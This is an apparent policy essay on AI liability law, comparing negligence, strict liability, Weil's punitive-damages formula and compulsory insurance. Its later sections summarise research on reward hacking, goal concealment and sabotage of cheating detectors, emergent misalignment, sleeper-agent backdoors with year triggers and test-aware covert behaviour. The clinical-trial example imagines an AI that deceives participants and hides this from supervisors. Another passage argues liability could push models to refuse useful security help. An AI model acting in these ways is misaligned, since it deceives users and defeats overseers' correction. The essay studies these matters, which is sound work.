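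Character.AI had far less to lose. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, a buyer bid roughly $32 million for its platform, subject to a court's approval. The suits over teenagers' deaths may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the bid would cover only three deaths at $10 million each, which suggests that little may be left for anyone who wins damages later.

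Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. Under strict liability, a precaution only lowers the chance that the developer will have to pay. In the example, the $50 million precaution would remove the developer's whole 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything under negligence, but only half of it under strict liability. The developer would therefore take the precaution under negligence if it were worth more than $500 billion, compared with $1 trillion under strict liability.

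Ramakrishnan uses this as an argument against strict liability for AI. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practices may save the company from ruin, which they cannot say if the company will be liable however careful it is.

But Ramakrishnan's own figures show how limited this advantage is. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can lower the chance to 1 per cent for $10 million, to 0.5 per cent for $50 million or to 0.1 per cent for $200 million. The developer would choose the $10 million option under strict liability, and the $50 million option under negligence if courts accepted that as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the $200 million option, which is best for society. But the developer's expected loss without precautions is only $100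 million (2 per cent of $5 billion), so it would never spend $200 million to avoid it. If courts insisted on the $200 million option, the developer would choose the $10 million one and risk being found negligent.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI systems

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, requiring them to carry insurance, and using punitive damages to charge them for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

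American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone is careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds the handling of nuclear waste and argues that courts should extend the doctrine to advanced AI. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies. Weil thinks training and releasing systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals should qualify, though he doubts that courts will agree soon.

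Weil's main complaint about negligence is that the victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lone driver needed such a heavy car. Weil argues in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, that courts would likewise not normally ask whether a developer should have built a certain kind of model at all. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the victim may have no precaution to point to.

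Ramakrishnan disagrees. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He sees no reason why a jury couldn't reach the same conclusion about a model. A developer that argued in its defence that nobody could have controlled its model would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence in court, as all had claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

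This answer is good for models that are obviously too dangerous to release, but less convincing for a developer that does everything its competitors do and still causes harm. Negligence law would usually require only that the developer use established methods, while strict liability would give it a reason to look for better ones. Weil considers this one of strict liability's main advantages, since established methods are not yet good enough.

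Existing precedents also weigh against holding developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A terrorist who used a model to make a weapon would therefore be strictly liable, but the model's developer might not be. The activity must also be uncommon, which will be harder to argue as more companies release models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could override both limits, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help surely qualifies. The ability to find flaws in complicated software might qualify too, but programmers use it to fix those flaws.

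### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because no rule can make a bankrupt developer pay for a catastrophe. Weil would therefore make developers pay punitive damages earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a much larger one.

In Weil's main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When the system cannot find enough willing participants, it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. The company presumably believed the system was safe, but it could not have been sure that any failure would be this limited. Suppose a jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is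 an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

The general formula is in Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
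| *S* | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| *N* | Expected harm from catastrophes too large for victims to collect damages | $2 billion |
| *CP* | Compensation for this plaintiff's own injury | $100,000 |
| *CT* | Total expected harm of the kind victims can collect damages for | $10 million |
| *EP* | How much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk | Equal to *EA* |
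| *EA* | The average of that effect over all the injuries that victims can collect damages for | Equal to *EP* |

The formula would change the decision of the developer worth $100 billion. Without the precaution, the developer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so *N* is $1 billion. The precaution costs $50 million and halves *N*. If the developer expects to pay *N* through smaller cases, it takes the precaution because doing so saves it $500 million.

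*EP* and *EA* are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2.

Suppose that only 50 of the participants fell ill because the system lied to them, and that the other 50 fell ill because it misread the units of a dose. A system that lies to get its way might do so again when far more is at stake, so *EP* is 0.9 for the first group. Preventing unit errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so *EP* is 0.1 for the second group, and the average is 0.5. Each person in the first group would receive $36 million in punitive damages and each person in the second $4 million, which still adds up to $2 billion.

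Weil includes this term because firms might otherwise remove the warning signs and leave the danger. Fixing the dosing errors could be cheap. If every participant's claim were worth $20 million, the fix might spare the developer half of its punitive damages while leaving the system almost as dangerous as before. With the elasticities, the fix would spare the developer only a tenth of those damages. Training the system not to deceive people would spare it much more.

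*CT* provides some further protection. If a filter blocks half of the system's lies before anyone reads them, fewer people fall ill, but each of them can claim a larger share of *N*. The developer pays less compensation but the same punitive damages. This works only while some victims remain. A developer that prevented every small harm without making a catastrophe less likely would pay nothing, a danger Weil acknowledges in the interview.

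### How often near misses happen

The formula is less reliable when small harms are unlikely. Suppose the clinical trial had only a 1-in-10 chance of going wrong. If the developer pays $2 billion only when the trial goes wrong, it pays $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula avoids this if *CT* is the harm that the developer should have expected beforehand, which is $1 million. The punitive damages then rise to $20 billion, and the average payment rises to $2 billion, which matches the risk. But Weil also suggests that, in practice, juries could mostly base *CT* on the harm a system has actually done, in which case the developer would again pay too little.

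Punitive damages based on the expected harm could also exceed what a developer can pay. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100, the damages would have to be $200 billion, more than Anthropic had on hand, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses before a catastrophe. He doesn't think the proposal needs many, because a developer that expects to pay for a near miss will try to avoid it.

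The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a near miss, but the company may have no claim because its losses were probably purely financial. Punitive damages generally require a successful claim, so Weil's formula would not have applied to one of the clearest warnings of 2026 unless courts also widened developers' duty of care, as Ramakrishnan suggests.

### Limits on punitive damages

Under existing law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would not owe them. Weil argues that this requirement makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence, because ordinary damages can be too low even when nobody acted maliciously. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s about wrongdoers who often escape liability, but courts did not adopt it. Weil expects courts not to adopt his argument either, so he puts more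 hope in legislation.

A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but the Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. If courts capped the ratio at nine to one, the 100 participants would get $90 million in punitive damages between them, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay.

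The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the case. This may be an even bigger obstacle, because nearly everyone a catastrophe could have killed would not be part of the case. A 1993 decision is more helpful. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent claim to oil and gas rights that had cost the victim only $19,000, taking into account how much the scheme could have cost if it had succeeded. Weil thinks that a statute announcing such damages in advance might satisfy the Constitution, since one of the Court's concerns is whether companies had fair notice.

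The size of the awards could also make them unpopular. A participant who suffered $100,000 in harm would become a multimillionaire, the kind of lottery that Dean Ball dislikes about tort suits. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) describes a possible reform in which part of the money would go into an AI safety fund. The developer would pay just as much, so its incentives would stay the same.

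### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

A jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests starting with specific ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is able to do it and the chance that it would do it if able. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system could run a cyberattack costing $1 trillion, and a 1 per cent chance that it would if it could. That would add $1 billion to *N*. The total would be a minimum, because evaluators will miss some of the ways the system could cause a catastrophe.

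The jury should judge the developer by what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or released the system. The failure can still be evidence of this. If the system deceived people in a clinical trial, that may show the developer should have noticed its dishonesty before release. But jurors who have just heard about 100 sick people may find it hard to imagine how the risk looked beforehand.

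Experts would disagree enormously about the probability of a catastrophe. If one put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.02 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the developer would owe $200 million or $20 billion, depending on which estimate was used. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting jurors' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, though he would welcome a good approximation that is easier to apply.

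He has two replies to the objection that nobody can estimate such a chance. The first, which is fair, is that regulators also need an estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and they have to make it before the system has failed. The second is that juries can make large errors as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is less convincing for developers close to bankruptcy, because the errors do not cancel out. A developer with $5 billion pays all of an award that is too low but only part of a $20 billion award that is too high.

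### Benefits to people outside the sale

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for harm to outsiders without crediting them for the benefits outsiders receive. Suppose a model explains a flaw in widely used software to 1,000 programmers, whose repairs save other people $1 million. One user exploits the same explanation and does $400,000 of damage. The developer earns $1,000 from the conversations. Society is better off with the explanation, but a strictly liable developer would lose $399,000 by letting the model give it, and so would train the model to refuse.

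Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general grant would not change what the model does. The developer would get the grant whether or not the model explained the flaw, so refusing would still save it $399,000. To change the model's behavior, the government would have to pay for useful answers in particular circumstances, and he doubts it could run such a scheme.

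Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday questions, such as those about medicine or code, where useful answers greatly outnumber harmful ones. Weil's case is stronger for abilities that few people need, such as designing a pathogen. Weil also points out that liability reduces the benefits only if making systems safer also makes them less useful. Otherwise, liability mostly pushes developers to make their systems safer.

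A legislature could adopt Weil's punitive damages without adopting strict liability, since he says they could apply in cases of ordinary negligence. Courts could then consider the benefits to outsiders when deciding whether a developer was careless, and still make a careless developer pay for the catastrophe it risked.

### What insurers could require

Weil also wants the law to require insurance before a developer trains or deploys an advanced system, with more coverage for more dangerous abilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and set the amount of coverage. The developer could go ahead if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford, or if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. The decision would then involve someone more cautious than a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

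Insurers could influence training through their prices. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion in coverage and the insurer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of paying the full amount. The annual premium must be at least $10 million to cover the expected loss. If safety training lowered the chance to 1 in 10,000, the premium could fall to $1 million, so training that cost $5 million would pay for itself within a year. The insurer would want evidence of the lower risk, such as test results or access for its own experts. Developers would have to provide that evidence to get the lower premium, so the insurer's requirements would in effect become safety rules.

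Unless the law requires insurance, developers have less reason to buy enough of it. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. Seventy percent of the premium covers losses that the person could never have paid. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) argues that requiring insurance solves this problem, but makes people more careful only if insurers can see how careful they are. Otherwise, it makes them less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. His earlier paper observes that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device, but not how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could more easily check whether a developer had installed a filter than whether its staff took warning signs seriously.

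Many insurers are trying to avoid these risks for now because, according to EconoFact, they lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the costs could be extremely high. Some exclude certain AI incidents, although many existing cyber and general liability policies already cover them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Exclusions may be hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved, for example in a fraud.

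An exclusion gives a business a reason to avoid AI or to ask the developer to cover its losses, but it gives the developer no guidance on how to train a safer model. A few specialist insurers set more specific requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells coverage for AI agents together with a safety standard that requires regular outside testing. The standard addresses failures that businesses already worry about, such as leaked data and false statements.

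Cyber insurance suggests that better rules may take a long time to develop. According to Semafor, insurers had difficulty pricing cyber risks in the 2010s and suffered massive losses, then raised premiums, narrowed coverage and used more data. Many also began to demand basic precautions, such as a second login step for employees. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, argue that it has done little to make companies more secure. Insurers struggled to learn which precautions worked, partly because lawyers kept the findings of investigations confidential in case of lawsuits. AI developers have the same reason for secrecy, and their models change faster than most companies' computer networks.

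### Losses too large to insure

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list a wide range of dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic considers a catastrophe.

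Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe could cause. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

Weil believes the largest policies currently cover about $10 billion, or 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Like a judgment-proof developer, an insurer with that limit would not pay for losses beyond it. The $50 million precaution against a $10 trillion catastrophe would save this insurer only $500,000 in expected payouts, so it would never offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution. The policy would have to cover $1 trillion before the expected saving reached $50 million. Insurers therefore have more reason to write rules about harms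 within their policy limits than about catastrophes.

The punitive damages Weil proposes could give insurers a reason to care about catastrophes, because a near miss would become expensive. But California, where several of the leading developers are based, does not let companies insure against punitive damages. Unless the law changed, insurers there would have no reason to price that risk, so developers themselves would have to respond to the threat of damages.

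Nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators buy insurance and limited their liability, leaving the public to bear the rest. Today each large plant carries about $500 million in private coverage. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Because one company's accident can cost them all money, operators have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects plants, and their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

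A similar pool could give leading AI developers a reason to check one another's safety work, which competition now discourages. But $16 billion would cover less than 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the nuclear law as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that it limits liability for the losses he most wants developers to prevent. He thinks the limit is more acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas no one can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system.

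Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms need different liability rules, and consider how the availability of insurance should affect how much liability is reasonable. That approach could lead to less liability for a catastrophe that no insurer will cover. Weil, by contrast, holds that a developer should not deploy a system if it can persuade neither an insurer nor its own investors to bear the risk.

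## Which harms liability pressure reaches

Lawsuits, laws and proposals on AI liability give developers reason to train against different behaviours, and only some cover catastrophic harm.

| Source of pressure | Who can sue | Harm covered | Standard | What to train against | Does it reach catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits over self-harm | Users and families | Death and injury of users | Reasonable care; safe design | Help with suicide, flattery, fostering dependence, affirming delusions | Hardly |
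| Suits over violence | Victims and families | Death and injury of strangers | Reasonable care, if a duty exists | Help with planning attacks, affirming delusions about others | Partly, as a precedent for weapons |
| State suits | Attorneys general | Deception, danger to the public | Honest claims and fair business practices | Breaking advertised safeguards, hacking by agents | Possibly, since no victim has to prove a loss |
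| Ramakrishnan's wider duty | Victims, including those who lose only money | Acts that would be crimes or intentional torts | Reasonable care | Fraud, theft and hacking by agents | Up to what the developer can pay |
| EU directive | Individuals | Injury, property damage, lost personal data | The safety the public may expect | Any dangerous reply | Only afterwards |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Individuals and attorneys general | Injury, financial loss, distress | Reasonable care and strict liability | Dangerous advice, manipulation | Mostly afterwards |
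| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's Attorney General | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Reasonable care, before any harm | Help with weapons, autonomous crime | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Attorneys general | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses | The developer's own framework | Whatever the framework promises | Yes, but the developer sets the standard |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Victims, if the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The developer's own protocol | Nothing specific | It would reduce the pressure |
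| Weil's punitive damages | Victims of near misses | Their injury, plus the catastrophe risked | Strict liability | Deception and other signs of a larger danger | Yes, if near misses come first |

Developers get the most specific guidance from the private suits, and they have already retrained models on several of the behaviours named in them. After a disaster, a developer may be unable to pay, and Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or socially undesirable.

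### What people have sued over

In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *tort case tracker* listed 13 product liability suits and six defamation suits against AI companies. Frances and Pierre (2026) describe at least ten suits known by the end of that year, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of the ten died by suicide. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death, 37 of them about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The suit that nonprofits filed in November is unusual in accusing developers of knowingly creating catastrophic risks (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

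| Harm alleged | Suits | Defendants | Source and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Tumbler Ridge | 37 | OpenAI | Harrison Dupré, September 2026 |
| Other psychological harm, injury or death | More than 13 | OpenAI | Harrison Dupré, September 2026 |
| Harm to users of Character.AI | 5 | Character.AI and Google | ChatGPT Is Eating the World, November 2025 |
| Defamation | 6 | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | ChatGPT Is Eating the World, November 2025 |
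| False claims of safety, brought by states | 9 | OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026 |
| Collection of children's data | 1 | OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026 |
| Hacking by AI agents | 2 | OpenAI | Filed September and November 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | Five developers | CBS News, November 2026 |

These counts come from different dates and may overlap, so they don't add up to a reliable total. The number of suits is also a poor measure of how often a harm occurs. The largest group came from a single attack because it had so many victims, and that group had grown to 41 suits by November. Liability pressure can therefore reach an event with dozens of casualties, as long as the developer still exists and can pay damages.

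According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Megan Garcia's case ended that month with a dismissal that bars her from bringing the same claims again. Developers are responding to the risk of losing such cases, and nearly all of that risk comes from harm to users and from a single shooting.

### Bad behaviour can spread

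Training a model not to encourage suicide might also make it less willing to deceive its developer, or it might teach the model only how to handle conversations about suicide. In the first case only, liability for small harms would also reduce catastrophic risk without extra work by developers. The clearest evidence that behaviour can spread comes from researchers who trained models to behave badly.

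In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose replies contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In another version of the training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the model did not turn hostile. Apparently, the model generalised from the ill will implied by hiding the flaws, not from the flawed code itself.

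Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the same effect later in 2025 with examples closer to the lawsuits. They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time.

These researchers wrote the bad examples on purpose, but Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in November 2025 that something similar can happen in more realistic training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program report success without passing its tests. Then they trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about concealing its goals in about half of its answers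 to questions about them, and when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

A rule that keeps bad medical advice out of a model's training might therefore prevent other bad behavior too. But in Anthropic's experiment, the trouble came from a model faking passing tests during training. That cheating hurt no outsider who could sue over it, so liability gives a developer little direct reason to stop it.

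### Whether good behaviour spreads too

The evidence on good behaviour is less direct. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had begun giving misaligned answers after training on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. The misaligned answers disappeared. This shows that narrow training can have broad benefits, but here it restored an earlier disposition, which is probably easier than instilling a new one.

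In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to consult a short set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task or withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

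In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a test of whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI makes it behave better. They trained models from scratch, adding synthetic documents to the training data about AI systems that acted as their developers intended. The models' score on a test of misalignment fell from 45 to 9 per cent, and later training weakened the effect without removing it. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters.

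The two experiments that taught new good behaviour first taught the model how an AI system should treat the people in charge of it. None of the three experiments trained a model on the behaviours in the lawsuits and then tested whether it would help with weapons or try to escape control. A developer could do this fairly cheaply by training one copy of a model to respond well to suicidal and deluded users and another on the same amount of ordinary conversation, then giving both copies agentic tasks in which cheating or breaking into a system would help them succeed.

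### Good behaviour that stops at the chat window

Anthropic's cheating experiment contains the most worrying result for liability. After standard safety training on chat-style requests, the misbehaving model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that responded only to suits over conversations could end up with a model that scores very well on mental health tests but misbehaves as an agent.

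Training on a more varied set of situations worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The second method reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time. As with the security class, the wider misbehaviour seems to have depended more on how the model interpreted the act than on the act itself.

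Other researchers have built models that behave well until a cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to recognise their cue more accurately. Betley and colleagues later trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the hero of *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's villain. The researchers built these models deliberately, so the results do not show how often such models arise by accident, but they do show that good behaviour in a developer's tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

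How a developer complies may also affect the model's behavior in other situations. Filters and age checks leave the model's dispositions unchanged, but training it to follow a rule written mainly to protect the company could make them worse. Anthropic warned in 2026 that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The experiments with insecure code make this plausible, though they did not test it.

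Weil accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe by as much. He sees no strong reason to expect this, and under his punitive damages formula a developer would get less credit for such fixes. The Anthropic result is a reason to be less confident than he is, because ordinary safety training, the obvious fix, removed the visible problem but left much of the dangerous one. On present evidence, suits over small harms probably reduce catastrophic risk somewhat if the developer responds by improving its training broadly, but very little if it only improves its chat scores.

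### Reasons not to look for danger

A developer can only train against dangers it knows about, and liability may discourage it from looking for others, because its test results can become evidence against it. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits give them another, as they have with toxic chemicals.

In other industries, regulators can counteract this problem. American agencies can require chemical companies to test their substances and carmakers to recall dangerous cars. AI developers face no comparable American regime, since even SB 53 lets them decide what to assess. The problem is also worse for AI because some of the gravest risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood.

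Negligence and strict liability give developers different reasons to avoid creating evidence. Under negligence, a victim has to prove carelessness, and a memo about an unfixed danger may provide the proof. Under strict liability, the victim can win without the memo, though it could still increase the award. But the victim still has to show that the model caused the harm, and a strictly liable developer has more reason to keep evidence of causation from existing, because it has almost no defence once causation is proved.

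Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would leave the developer without logs of what an attacker did with the model. In the example, publishing the weights creates a 2 per cent chance of a $100 million attack, which victims could trace to the model 10 per cent of the time. Hosting the model instead lowers the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, but victims could trace it 80 per cent of the time.

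| | Publish the weights | Host the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to victims | $2 million | $1 million |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected payment under negligence, if courts consider only hosting reasonable | $200,000 | Nothing |

Strict liability would reward the developer for choosing the more dangerous release. Negligence would favour the safer one, but only if a court found publication careless, and many supporters of open models would dispute that it is.

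### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information. To prove negligence, lawyers have to investigate what a company tested, what its staff warned about and which precautions it rejected. The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that this is an advantage of negligence over strict liability, under which lawyers can win without investigating these things. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private litigation helped bring about car recalls, and several studies that found companies feared damage to their reputation more than the money they might lose in court.

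The suits against OpenAI partly support this argument. The Raines' complaint put the company's filter data and its hurried testing before the public, and a judge has ordered OpenAI to release the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. Plaintiffs would probably keep looking for evidence of bad conduct even if they no longer had to prove carelessness, because such evidence can bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan relies on this to defend his malfunction rule, which would let some plaintiffs reach a jury without such evidence. He also thinks it is wrong to make a victim with a good claim bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

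Lawsuits are better at exposing how a developer handled a known harm than at discovering a new one. A court can only order a company to hand over what exists, so if a developer never tested whether its model would help with a pathogen, there is no result to disclose. Courts also limit disclosure to what is relevant to the case. A suit over a suicide will bring out tests of how the model responds to suicidal users, and probably nothing about biological weapons. Settlements often end the case before much becomes public.

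### Racing ahead to avoid ruin

A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent the largest harms. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a developer behave worse after an accident. If the developer expects the damages to ruin it, its owners have little left to lose and may take on a risky project that could earn enough to save the company.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion and expects to owe $30 billion for an accident. If it does nothing, its owners end up with nothing. It could instead spend $10 billion rushing out a new model with a 10 per cent chance of earning $40 billion. If the model succeeds, the developer pays its victims and its owners keep $20 billion. If the model fails, the owners still end up with nothing and the victims receive $10 billion less. A healthy company would not spend $10 billion for an expected return of $4 billion,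 but the owners of this one gain $2 billion on average. If the rush also brings a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, it imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on everyone else.

Negligence weakens this incentive, because the developer might still win the first case and a jury might hold further recklessness against it. Ramakrishnan says the prospect of a government bailout does not remove the danger, because directors expect to lose much of their own money and standing if the company fails. Bankruptcy gives some protection, since a court supervises the company's unusual spending and creditors can object. But a lawsuit over a major accident could take years, and the managers would stay in charge meanwhile.

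### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers without independent investigators, one of several proposals that would penalize ignorance. Under another, a developer that lost a suit would pay extra if it had neither disclosed the harmful incident nor taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose it. Under a third, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the developer had hired no independent investigators or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used.

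The extra penalty for staying silent would have to be large. Suppose an incident does $1 million of harm and the victims have a 20 per cent chance of tracing it to the model without the developer's help. Without the penalty, silence costs the developer $200,000 on average, while disclosure costs $1 million. To make silence as expensive as disclosure, the penalty would have to be $4 million on top of the $1 million in damages, because a 20 per cent chance of paying $5 million costs $1 million on average.

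Personal liability could influence directors even when the company is close to ruin. Directors decide whether to release a model, and losing their savings would matter a great deal to them, even though those savings would compensate few victims of a catastrophe. A director could reduce the risk of personal liability by hiring investigators, and "hire investigators" is a much clearer instruction than "take reasonable care".

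All of these penalties depend on somebody winning a lawsuit, and the directors' liability would usually begin only after a catastrophe.

### Liability or regulation in advance

Weil would put liability at the centre of AI governance. He argues that regulators know less than developers and will make some rules too strict and others too lax, whereas strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better safety methods themselves.

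In a May 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues gave liability a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived and to support it afterwards. They credited tort law with some advantages that Weil would recognise. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and a company would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But they would probably have chosen regulation if they had to pick one.

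One of the three, Ketan Ramakrishnan, then leaned further towards liability. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that September, he argued for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that such capabilities were emerging. He now thinks that regulation in advance is urgent and that liability alone is in some respects perverse, because it discourages the investigations everyone depends on.

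Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reach a broadly similar conclusion from the history of cybersecurity. They disagree most sharply with Weil over whether insurers would make developers more careful, given how little cyber insurers achieved.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Weil's compulsory insurance could stop a release before any harm occurs, so it is a form of regulation, as he partly admits. He also accepts that developers may need direct rules and government help to protect their models from foreign states. He concedes that liability cannot cover every indirect harm. For example, if Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a harmful system to stay ahead of them, no court would hold Meta liable.

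Weil and supporters of regulation still disagree about when someone can best judge a risk. Weil trusts juries because they see how a system failed, but this helps only if a smaller failure comes before a larger one and leads to a lawsuit. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently led to no claim for damages. It is also a problem for supporters of regulation, because California's frontier AI law did not even require OpenAI to report it.
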